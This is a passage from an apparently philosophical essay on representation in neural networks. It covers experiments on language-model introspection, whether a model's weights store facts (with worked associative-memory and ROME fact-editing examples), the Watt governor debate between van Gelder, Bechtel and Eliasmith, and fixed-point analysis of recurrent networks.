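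Lindsey's best evidence for a more demanding kind of use comes from another test, in which the experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally disowned the word, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had injected "bread" into the activations beforehand. The model's answer about its own conduct thus depended partly on an earlier state, which is close to the use that Singh and colleagues ask for. However, a mechanism that merely compared the earlier activations with the word could produce the same result, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate states that represent other states.

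Evidence from other methods is divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their dispositions to respond in certain ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed. In one study it cites, a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its behaviour without any second-order state, by working out what it would answer and reading off the result. Lindsey's effect also does not appear in every model, as *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports.

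Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, test a model's self-reports without using injections. They trained a model to choose on behalf of invented characters, for instance between washing machines for "Gregor Samsa". Each character's preferences were set by random numbers that the model never saw. Separately, they asked the model how much weight the character gave to features such as noise and price. After 1,000 training steps, the reported weights correlated only weakly (0.25) with the weights implied by the model's choices. After 3,000 steps the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The model could not have worked out random preferences from common sense, so its reports must have drawn on what it had learned.

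They then compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause, which is what Atkinson and colleagues mean by a grounded report.

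A state can cause both a model's choice and its report without representing a preference. If one state makes the model choose the quiet machine and say that noise matters, the state may simply have two effects. Such a direct shared cause also leaves less room for misrepresentation, because anything that changes the state will change both the choice and the report. To represent the preference, the state would have to be able to misrepresent it, for example by leading the model to report that price matters most while it kept choosing the quietest machine.

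## Whether weights hold knowledge or only dispositions

A language model keeps only its weights from training, so if it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" today and again next month, the weights must be the reason. Researchers therefore tend to say that the weights store the fact. Ramsey thinks the weights only dispose the model to answer "Paris", and that a disposition to give an answer does not represent anything.

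### Dennett's chess program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in a 1982 essay. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the three as follows:

- An **explicit** representation is a physical item that has a content and that the system can interpret and use, such as a database entry that reads "Eeyore is a donkey".
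- An **implicit** representation follows logically from explicit ones. If the database also contains "All donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if nobody has ever asked.
- A **tacit** representation is built into the way a system works. A pocket calculator answers "4" to "2 + 2" without looking up a rule, because engineers arranged its circuits to give the answers that arithmetic requires.

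The designer of a chess program once told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to an opponent, who can usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contains no explicit statement that the queen should come out early.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that a program can represent a goal explicitly even if no line of its code states that goal. A program with the general rule "deploy the highest-rated piece" might construct the explicit goal "deploy the queen" while it runs. Dennett's example is interesting only if the program never constructs such a goal, and Cummins describes several ways in which it could still bring its queen out early.

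One possible reason the program brings its queen out too early is the order in which it considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with the weakest and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. If it also rates moves by how aggressive they are, few early moves will score well, and it will turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, the cause may lie partly in the opponents. The program may have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good players exploit until only the queen can protect its knights.

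Cummins also considers a program that does contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen early. The program executes the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, but never reasons from it or checks it against evidence. It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it keeps a record of them that it can reason from and update.

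The instruction may also be in a file on the computer's disk, but Cummins notes that the software running the chess program reads that file, and the chess program does not. A neural network's weights are likewise numbers in a file that the software running the network reads, but no unit in the network reads them. A unit receives only activations that the weights have already scaled. In Cummins's terms, the network executes its weights and does not represent them. He would still let us say that the network contains "inexplicit information", meaning information that no state in the system has as its content.

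### Ramsey's case against tacit representation

*Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, a summary of Ramsey's book, describes tacit representation as lacking "representation vehicles", and this is the main difficulty in applying the notion to weights. Training adjusts the weights together, and a large share of them affect any given answer. No separate item stands for the Eiffel Tower's location, so there is nothing for later parts of the network to use. We can still say that the network as a whole is disposed to answer "Paris", which no one disputes.

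Spitzer replies that tacit representations meet Dretske's two conditions for representation because they carry information and have the function of carrying it. A swimmer who can do a flip turn has information about how to do one, and the structures that make this possible carry that information. Likewise, a calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic, and their designers gave them that function. Spitzer extends this to female crickets, whose bodies respond to the frequency of the male's song and turn them towards its source. On Spitzer's view, their anatomy therefore tacitly represents how to find a mate.

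The reply stretches Dretske's account. For Dretske, a state carries information about a condition because it varies with that condition, as a fuel gauge varies with the level of petrol. The calculator's circuits don't vary with anything in arithmetic, so Spitzer relies on an everyday sense of "information" to cover them. Spitzer also says the system doesn't use a tacit representation the way it uses an explicit one, because the tacit representation is whatever gives the system its disposition. But Ramsey's challenge is to explain how a system uses a state as standing for something, so Spitzer concedes most of what Ramsey wants.

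Still, no system can do without dispositions. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, draws on Dennett to explain why. If a chess player chooses moves by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move on that mental board, which is almost the same problem. Adding another inner picture would only postpone the explanation, so at some point the system must respond in the right way without consulting one. A network could therefore play legal knight moves through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no state that represents the rule about knights.

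This matters for research that tries to list everything a model represents. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many directions, called features, which researchers then try to interpret. One from Anthropic had 34 million features, and its developers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more to find. Smith thinks a key reason for such estimates is that models can state facts for which nobody has found a feature. The inference works only if a model must have a separate feature for each fact it knows. If some of its knowledge is tacit, a longer list of features won't include it.

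### Ramsey, Stich and Garon: which belief did the work?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made a related argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, seventeen years before Ramsey's book. They begin with how people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour. We treat beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that can be active on one occasion and idle on another. The three call this assumption propositional modularity.

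They illustrate it with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact would let him conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume that the question of which one he used has a true answer. We also assume that people can lose beliefs one at a time. Someone could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

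The researchers then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases (constants added to a unit's input). It learned to judge all sixteen propositions correctly. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training data.

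Each answer depended on many weights, and each weight contributed to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a part in a given answer. They don't claim that human memory works like this, but they argue that if it does, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

To strengthen the point, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained Network B on the same propositions as Network A plus "Fish have eggs". In a database, the extra fact would be one more entry. But the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Training a network twice on the same data from different random starting weights can also produce widespread differences, which weakens this comparison. Changing one fact in a network that has already learned the others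 would be more informative.

Ramsey and colleagues discuss three ways to find beliefs in Network A after all:

- A belief might be the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives a proposition. But the pattern disappears when the input changes, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it.
- A belief might be the disposition to produce that pattern. This does last, but they see no way to say that one such disposition was active in a particular inference while another was idle.
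- The network might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence alone. They concede that finding a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they think that critics have to show it is likely.

The 1990 argument is milder than the one in Ramsey's book. It rules out separate beliefs in the network, but still allows that the weights collectively encode the propositions. In the book, Ramsey rejects collective encoding too.

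### An associative memory

Separate items can be stored in the same weights and each retrieved exactly. An associative memory stores pairs of vectors and, given one vector of a pair (the key), returns the other (the value). Multiplying each value by its transposed key (the key written as a row) produces a matrix, and the sum of these matrices forms the memory's weights.

Suppose one key stands for the Eiffel Tower and its value for Paris, while the other key stands for the Brandenburg Gate and its value for Berlin:

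- k₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₁ = (1, 1)
- k₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)

The matrix for the first pair has 1/√2 in all four positions. The matrix for the second has 1/√2 on the diagonal and −1/√2 in the other two positions. When we add them, the numbers off the diagonal cancel:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = √2 × I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The memory returns both stored vectors exactly, since Wk₁ = √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), which is Paris, and Wk₂ = (1, −1), which is Berlin.

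But the pairs that went into W can't be recovered from it. Storing the key (1, 0) with the value (√2, 0), and the key (0, 1) with the value (0, √2), would have produced exactly the same matrix. So would storing any two perpendicular keys of length 1, each with a value √2 times itself. There are infinitely many such lists, and W "stores" all of them equally well. W just makes every vector √2 times longer, so it differs only in scale from a layer that copies its input.

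This supports Ramsey, because saying that W is disposed to lengthen vectors describes it completely. Saying that W stores the location of the Eiffel Tower adds information about how someone built it, but not about what it does.

A defender of stored knowledge can answer that W is part of a larger system. If the earlier layers send it only k₁ and k₂, and the later layers treat (1, 1) as Paris, then the other lists make no difference to the system. This is a good answer, but it places the fact in W and the surrounding layers together. Cummins makes a similar point about directions to his house. "Two lefts, a right" leads there only from a certain starting point, so someone who has only the directions can't work out where he lives.

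### Davies's conditions, and Budding's case that language models meet them

The philosopher Martin Davies looked for something between explicit knowledge of a rule and behaviour that merely fits it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses an image classifier to explain why fitting a rule is not enough. If every cat in the pictures has pointy ears and slitted pupils, a successful classifier fits both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a dog with slitted pupils could show which rule fits better, but not what inside the network produces the behaviour.

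Davies proposed three conditions in 1990 for tacit knowledge of a rule:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity.** When a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the system must be responsible for all of them. Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor.
- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs in the group must share some physical property that brings this mechanism into play.

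Suppose a network answers "Paris" to many differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower. It meets the condition of causal systematicity if every prompt goes through the same mechanism, but not if it has memorised each prompt separately. Interventions can distinguish the two cases, because changing a shared mechanism should change the answers to all the prompts, whereas changing one memorised link should change the answer to only one.

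Davies thought networks with distributed representations would not meet the condition of syntactic structure. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so no single property would be present whenever the input concerns coffee.

Budding proposes relaxing the condition so that inputs need not share an identical property. It would be enough for the network to place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, because it tends to process nearby vectors similarly. Budding attributes this grouping of inputs to the embedding layer and says that its vectors reflect context. In standard language models, however, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector in every sentence, and later layers add the context. This partly helps Budding's case, since two prompts that mention coffee start with the same vector for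 that word. But the later layers then have to group together prompts that express the same fact in different words.

Even if language models meet all three conditions, Ramsey's objection remains. The conditions require the inputs and outputs to have meanings, but they don't require this of the mechanism between them, and Budding follows Davies on this point. A postal sorting machine could meet the conditions, though the chute for Paris holds no knowledge of where Paris is. The addresses on the letters and the labels on the bins have meanings, and one chute handles every letter for Paris because of a shared postcode. Ramsey could call a causal common factor a causal mediator that serves a whole group of inputs.

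Budding's argument still goes further than Ramsey's vase example, because Davies's conditions let us determine whether one mechanism or many produce a behaviour, which we can't do from a vase's disposition to break alone. We can then predict what will happen when a researcher intervenes. Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge in a stronger sense, and acknowledges that it is a limited form in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, a 2025 Cursor article from Eindhoven University of Technology.

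### Editing a fact

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who tried to find facts in language models and change them. They first used causal tracing, in which they corrupted a model's activations until it no longer answered correctly, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token's hidden state separately, after the attention heads have brought in information from other tokens.

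Meng and colleagues suggested that these MLPs work like associative memories, with a subject such as the Space Needle as the key and its properties as the value. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), replaces one value in an MLP with another. After one edit, the model answered as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Successful edits also changed the answers to paraphrased prompts and mostly left answers about unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this to be preliminary evidence of causal common factors, and so of tacit knowledge in at least some models.

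The small associative memory shows how such an edit works. If (−1, −1) stands for Rome, one moves the tower by subtracting the old value from the new one, multiplying the difference by the transposed key and adding the result to W. The new matrix has zeros on the diagonal and −√2 elsewhere.

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| k₁, the Eiffel Tower | (1, 1), Paris | (−1, −1), Rome |
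| k₂, the Brandenburg Gate | (1, −1), Berlin | (1, −1), Berlin |
| (0.8, 0.6), close to k₁ | (1.13, 0.85) | (−0.85, −1.13) |
| (1, 0), halfway between k₁ and k₂ | (1.41, 0) | (0, −1.41) |

The edit changes the tower's location and leaves the gate's location as Berlin. It also changes the output for the nearby key, as it should if that key comes from a paraphrase. But W had no separate part for the tower before the edit. One could change the output for (1, 0) just as precisely, without changing the output for (0, 1), even though nobody ever stored either pair. So a precise edit that generalises to paraphrases is not enough to show that a network had stored the fact as a separate item.

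In the last row, the edit has the side effect of turning the output by 90 degrees for a key that is only partly similar to k₁. Budding warns of similar problems in language models. Meng and colleagues' edits did not always generalise and sometimes changed unrelated answers. This may be because the same units take part in many computations, so changing them for one fact disturbs others. An edit could even make a model lose associations it had learned earlier. Budding also notes that the model in question, GPT-J, is an early one and that newer models need their own tests.

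### Where a fact seems to be and where editing works

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the editing results but found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the layers that causal tracing had picked out. The place where a fact seemed to be stored was not a reliable guide to the best place to change it.

Adding a second layer to the associative memory makes this less surprising. Suppose the second layer copies the output of W. We can leave W alone and replace the copying layer with a matrix that has zeros on the diagonal and −1 in the other two positions. This matrix turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) but still copies (1, −1). The system now gives Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, although the layer we edited never stored anything about the tower.

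Budding cautiously concludes that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factor, which might also extend over several layers or have backups elsewhere. The network could still store knowledge in these cases, just as a library can keep copies of a book in several branches. But these possibilities weaken the argument that a fact must be in a certain layer because an edit there changes it. In the Cursor article, Budding also stresses how hard it is to design an intervention whose effect comes from the intended change.

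### What would favour stored knowledge

The most useful edits would be those that also change answers to questions that don't paraphrase the edited fact. A nearby key changed along with k₁ in the associative memory, so a model could handle paraphrases merely because their hidden states are similar. Such similarity less easily explains why changing the tower's location in a model would change its answers about which language the ticket sellers speak or which train to take. In an example from Budding, a model that places the tower in Berlin says that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If such results held across many facts, they would suggest that the model uses the tower's location as a premise, which is one of Cummins's conditions for knowledge or belief.

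Researchers could also turn the Clouseau example into an experiment. They would teach a model that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, find a way to disable each fact separately, and then ask the model whether the butler is lying. If disabling the hotel fact changed the answer after some prompts, and disabling the train fact changed it after others, we could say which fact the model had relied on each time. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make sense of asking which fact Network A had relied on. Both facts would have to remain available for other questions, because an edit that changed only the answer about the butler might simply have blocked that answer.

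As a control to help rule out the problem with W, researchers could use the same method to edit arbitrary combinations of facts, or associations the model never learned. If these edits were just as precise, the precision would come from the method and not from how the model had organised its knowledge. If facts from training were consistently easier to change one at a time, the model would have something closer to the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely.

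Cummins's other condition, that a belief must be open to evidence, is harder for weights to meet. Training changes them in response to errors, but they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. If a user writes in a prompt that the tower has moved, this information can affect the output only through the model's activations.

Even a model that passed these tests might not have representations in its weights. When the input contains "The Eiffel Tower", an MLP may produce an activation that later layers use to answer questions about language, trains and landmarks. That activation would be a good candidate for representing the tower's location, while the weights would only dispose the model to produce it. Ramsey and colleagues rejected the view that beliefs are dispositions of this kind because they thought such dispositions could not be separately active. Passing the tests would answer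 that objection, and a model could then know where the tower is even when none of its states represents the fact.

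## The Watt governor and the dynamicist argument

Dynamicists explain behaviour with equations for how a system's quantities change over time. They doubt that saying one quantity represents another adds to the explanation. The best-known case for this view is the philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", whose central example is the Watt governor.

### Two ways to govern an engine

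A steam engine that drives a workshop's sewing machines speeds up when someone disconnects a few of them and slows down when the boiler pressure drops. James Watt's governor corrects for both. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

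Van Gelder compares this with an imaginary computational governor, which repeats a series of steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and return to step 1 if they match.
3. Measure the steam pressure.
4. Calculate how much the pressure should change.
5. Calculate how far the valve must turn to produce that change.
6. Turn the valve and return to step 1.

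The computational governor and Watt's governor both keep the speed steady. The computational governor divides the task among specialised parts, which pass each other representations of speed and pressure. In Watt's governor, everything moves at once, and van Gelder thinks nothing in it represents anything.

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, finds five differences between Watt's governor and the computational governor in an early draft of van Gelder's argument, but points out that they are not independent. As van Gelder uses the terms, computing means manipulating representations, and specialised parts communicate by exchanging them. If Watt's governor has no representations, then it doesn't compute and has no such parts, so neither of these differences can be used to show that it has no representations. Wheeler also answers the objection that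 van Gelder made the computational governor needlessly complicated. Even a simpler version that only looked up valve settings in a table, he argues, would still have to measure, compute and act in turn.

### The arm-angle equation

Van Gelder describes the movement of the arms with this equation:

θ'' = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − rθ'

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, θ' is the rate at which the angle is changing, and θ'' is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n reflects the gearing, so the spindle turns at speed nω. Each term on the right has a physical meaning:

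- **(nω)² cosθ sinθ** is the outward effect of the spinning, which grows with the square of the spindle's speed.
- **(g/l) sinθ** is the effect of gravity (g) pulling an arm of length l back towards the vertical.
- **rθ'** is the effect of friction at the hinges, which opposes any movement of the arms. Without it, they could go on swinging after every disturbance.

The arms hold a constant angle when θ' and θ'' are both zero. The effects of spinning and gravity then balance, which gives cosθ = g/(l(nω)²). If the arms are half a metre long, g/l is 9.8/0.5 = 19.6. At a spindle speed nω of 5 radians per second, cosθ = 19.6/25 = 0.784, and the arms settle at about 38°. At 6 radians per second, cosθ = 19.6/36 = 0.544, and they settle at about 57°. Below about 4.4 radians per second, they hang straight down.

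Suppose someone disconnects several sewing machines and the spindle's speed jumps from 5 to 6. At that instant the arms are still at 38°, the resting angle for a speed of 5. As they rise, the valve closes, so the engine slows before they have caught up. The angle therefore reliably matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, but the governor is most needed when the speed is changing.

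The equation takes the engine's speed as given. A second equation describes how that speed changes with the valve's opening, which depends on the arm angle. Dynamicists call two systems coupled when the state of each helps determine how the other changes. According to Wheeler, van Gelder wants to replace the claim that the angle represents the speed with the claim that the governor and the engine are coupled.

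### The argument

Van Gelder's reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. At most, the arm angle correlates with the engine's speed, and correlation is not enough for representation.
2. The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which is too complex a relationship to describe as one standing for the other.
3. Saying that the angle represents the speed adds nothing to the explanation of how the governor works.
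4. So the governor does its job without representations.
5. Cognition may be like the governor.
6. So cognition may work without representations.

Two of the main critics reject different halves of this argument. The philosopher William Bechtel thinks the governor is a good model for cognition but contains a representation. Chris Eliasmith accepts that the governor contains no representation but thinks it is a poor model for cognition.

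### Bechtel: the valve uses the angle

Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) starts from a definition that van Gelder accepts, in which a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, and adds that some part of the system must use the state. In the governor, the valve uses the arm angle. The flywheel's speed can't open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the valve could use.

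Bechtel doesn't think the mismatch while the speed is changing rules out representation, because representations can be wrong. He borrows Ruth Millikan's example of an instrument built to detect radiation leaks. If there has never been a leak, every alarm it has given was false, but the alarms still represent leaks. Similarly, a thermometer takes a while to reach a patient's temperature, and nobody concludes that it doesn't represent temperature.

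Van Gelder's deepest reason for calling representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply" is that angle and speed influence each other. Bechtel replies that a state can stand in for something it helps to change. A car's speedometer shows that Bechtel is right, because the needle represents the car's speed even though the driver responds to it by changing that speed. Van Gelder could object that a driver only glances at the needle, whereas the valve responds to the arms all the time. But it is hard to see why watching the needle constantly would stop it from representing the speed.

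Van Gelder's remaining claim is that representation adds nothing to the explanation, since standard explanations of the governor never mention it. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word because the connection is obvious in such a simple device. If someone didn't understand the governor, we would first point out that its arms register the engine's speed. This is true, but Ramsey could reply that someone who doesn't understand guns also needs to know that the firing pin responds to the trigger, even though the pin is only a relay.

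### Chemero's challenge and Nielsen's answer

In 2000, Chemero challenged representational explanation. He allowed that a representational description of the governor might be legitimate, but asked what it adds once we have the equations, which already predict how the arms and the engine will behave.

Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, endorses an answer that Nielsen gave in 2010. Nielsen solved the arm-angle equation for the engine's speed:

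ω = (1/n) √[(θ'' + (g/l) sinθ + rθ') / (cosθ sinθ)]

The angle of the arms alone doesn't determine the speed, but the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together do. When the spindle's speed jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are at 38° and not yet moving, but they are accelerating at about 5.35 radians per second squared. Putting these values into the formula gives nω = 6, the new speed. On this account, the arms never lagged behind the engine, and they seemed to only because we considered their angle and ignored how it was changing.

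The rate of change also distinguishes cases with the same angle. If r = 2 and the arms pass through 45° at a steady 1 radian per second, the spindle's speed is about 5.6 when they are rising and about 4.9 when they are falling. Nielsen concludes that we have to look at the arms' movement to find out what they represent. Bechtel takes this to answer Chemero, because it means the equation describes the content of the representation. If so, the dynamical and representational accounts are not rivals.

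The formula shows that the arms' movement carries information about the speed, at least when they aren't hanging straight down. But the valve must also use that information. Bechtel says the valve closes when the arms are rising and opens when they are falling, so it responds differently in the two cases. However, the linkage is rigid, so how far the valve is open depends only on the arms' angle. At 45°, the valve lets in the same amount of steam at the same boiler pressure whether the arms are rising or falling. Its movement follows theirs, and nothing in the governor combines the angle, rate and acceleration as the formula does. Someone with the equation can recover the exact speed, much as a probe on the edge network can recover which side of the image is brighter even though the network's output doesn't depend on it.

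Bechtel therefore has two options, and neither fully answers Chemero. He could say that the arms' whole movement represents the speed. That representation is accurate, but the valve doesn't use most of what makes it accurate. Or he could say that the angle alone represents the speed. The valve does use the angle, but the angle misrepresents the speed whenever the speed is changing. One could at least use this misrepresentation to explain why governors on more powerful engines made the speed swing endlessly above and below its target, by saying that the valve was acting on out-of-date information. But the two coupled equations also explain the swings, and they can predict how much friction would make the swings die out.

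### Representations in every control system?

Bechtel considers another objection, from Haselager and colleagues, that calling the angle a representation may help the person studying the governor without being true of the governor. He replies that the governor is a control system, in which one part, the controller, regulates another, which engineers call the plant. The controller can do this only if it carries information about the plant and uses that information to change what the plant does. Since these are the two relations that make something a representation, Bechtel proposes that representations belong to control systems in general. A state's content would then depend only on its present role in control, not on its evolutionary history.

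The proposal clearly answers the status question, but it also covers the thermostat. Bechtel would accept this, since he extends his account even to the chemical signals that steer bacteria. Ramsey would see the thermostat as another case where the ordinary word "controller" already describes the job.

Bechtel's main example is a better candidate for representation. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* leads to the production of a protein, PER, which suppresses the gene. As PER breaks down, the gene becomes active again, and the cycle repeats about every 24 hours. Like the clock in *Lavatera cretica*, such clocks keep running without daylight. They also affect when animals sleep. An animal that misses its usual sleeping time tends to wait for the next one, despite being short of sleep.

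Equations can describe the rise and fall of the protein PER in a fly's circadian clock, as they describe the motion of the governor's arms. But to explain why flies emerge from their pupae at dawn, we also have to relate that cycle to the time of day, which equations for the chemistry alone leave out. The clock is still a weaker case of representation than a map that an animal uses to work out a new route. But it can guide behaviour for days without input from what it tracks, whereas the governor's arms drop as soon as the spindle is disconnected from the engine.

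### Eliasmith: a poor model for cognition

*Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (Eliasmith, 1997) asks in what sense the mind could be like a governor. Van Gelder suggests that the governor could replace the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Turing machines have an exact mathematical definition, and one can prove that other systems are equivalent to them, but there is no comparable test for whether a brain is relevantly similar to a governor. The governor also isn't a basic building block of cognition in the way that artificial neurons are in connectionist models, and van Gelder doesn't say that it is.

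We could still draw lessons from the governor. Eliasmith thinks these lessons were already familiar, because connectionists had shown that very different systems can do the same task and had described their own networks as dynamical systems. This makes the governor a less original example, but it doesn't make van Gelder's conclusion false. Van Gelder claims only that cognition may be like the governor, and one example is enough to show that a control task can be done without step-by-step computation.

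Evidence that people think this way must come from models of thinking. Van Gelder presents one by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend as a model of high-level decision-making. Its equations describe how motivation, preference and action change together. Eliasmith objects that the version van Gelder uses concerns the decision to eat, which even simple animals make in response to hunger, and that Busemeyer and Townsend call their own theory computational.

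Eliasmith's most serious charge is that van Gelder brings representation back when he turns to cognition. Van Gelder allows that a dynamical model can contain representations, such as attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards and stays near. But at a fixed spindle speed of 5, the governor's arms return to their resting angle of 38° after a push, so that angle is also an attractor. Eliasmith asks why the governor would not be representational if so many things can be representations.

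Van Gelder could answer that an attractor represents something only when it plays the right role, and that the governor's resting angle doesn't. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a system's equations alone don't settle whether it has representations. His argument would then count against the view that thinking is step-by-step symbol manipulation, but not against representations in general. The governor also differs from the cases where representations seem most necessary. Bechtel cites the argument that planning requires representations because it concerns things that aren't present, whereas the governor is always connected to its engine.

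### The premise that matters

The comparison between the governor and cognition matters only if the governor works without representations. Van Gelder and Bechtel share a definition of representation and agree that correlation is not enough to meet it. The speedometer shows that mutual influence doesn't rule out representation. The two disagree about whether calling the arm angle a representation must also make the governor easier to explain. Van Gelder thinks it must, while Bechtel thinks it is enough that the valve uses the angle.

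The arm-angle equation leaves something out. Suppose an engineer replaces the arms with a small generator, which turns with the flywheel and produces more voltage as the engine speeds up, and a motor that closes the valve as the voltage rises. The equation no longer applies because there are no arms, but the new device can hold the engine steady in much the same way, because the generator, like the arms, responds to the engine's speed and adjusts the valve accordingly. Van Gelder is therefore wrong if he means that the equation tells us everything worth knowing about the governor.

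But both devices contain a causal mediator between the engine's speed and the valve, and we can describe this similarity without mentioning content. Bechtel has shown that we need a description of what the governor's parts do, not that this description must be representational. Van Gelder's conclusion about the governor therefore survives, but it does not extend to systems whose states keep guiding behaviour when what they track is absent. A trained recurrent network may be such a system, because its hidden state can preserve the effect of an input that has ended.

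## Dynamical explanations of recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates its hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state, using the same weights at every step. The update is hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where h is the hidden state, x is the input and F is the rule that the weights define. To explain such a network as a dynamical system, researchers work out where the hidden state goes as the network applies F repeatedly.

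### One unit that remembers one bit

The smallest example has a single unit, whose activation h becomes tanh(2h) at each step. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If h starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, then settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but any small change moves it to one of the other two values.

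A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. The fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96 are stable because the unit returns to them after a small push. Such points are called attractors. The fixed point at 0 is unstable.

Now let the unit receive an input x, so that h becomes tanh(2h + x). If the unit is at 0.96, a single pulse of −1 takes it down to 0.72, and it then climbs back. A pulse of −3 takes it to −0.80, and from there it moves to −0.96. The unit therefore remembers whether the last strong pulse was positive or negative, which is one bit of information. If its weight were 0.5 instead of 2, its only fixed point would be 0 and it would forget every pulse within a few steps. We can therefore explain how the unit remembers without claiming that 0.96 stands for anything.

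Brains may store some information in a similar way. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with rats that knew a square enclosure and a circular one. In four of the six animals, the place cells had a different firing pattern for each shape. When the experimenters put the rats in enclosures of intermediate shapes, the cells' activity switched abruptly from one pattern to the other, as one would expect if each pattern were an attractor. A similar experiment by another group found more gradual changes, so the hippocampus may not always work like this.

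### Finding the fixed points of a large network

One can plot the behaviour of a single unit, but not of a thousand. Running a large network until it settles finds its stable fixed points. It does not find saddles, which are fixed points that attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a method that finds both. It uses a quantity q, which is half the squared speed of the state. In a network that updates in steps, the speed is the distance that the state moves in one step, so:

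q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

This is zero only at a fixed point. The method has three stages:

1. **Minimise q.** Hold the input constant, start from many states that the network passes through during its task, and adjust each one to make q as small as possible. If q reaches zero, the result is a fixed point. If q is merely tiny, it is a slow point, where the state hardly moves during the task.
2. **Linearise.** Near a fixed point h*, the update is approximately hₜ − h* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h*). Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much a small change in each unit changes every unit at the next step.
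3. **Find the eigenvalues of J.** Each eigenvalue is the factor by which a small displacement in a certain direction grows or shrinks per step. Displacements shrink if its size is below 1, grow if it is above 1 and persist if it is close to 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state also rotates.

For the single unit, J is the slope of tanh(2h), which is 2 at h = 0 and about 0.17 at ±0.96. A displacement of 0.01 therefore doubles near 0 but shrinks to 0.0017 near 0.96. Minimising q is useful because it can find unstable fixed points that running the network would miss. From h = 0.3, running the network leads to 0.96, whereas minimising q leads to the unstable point at 0.

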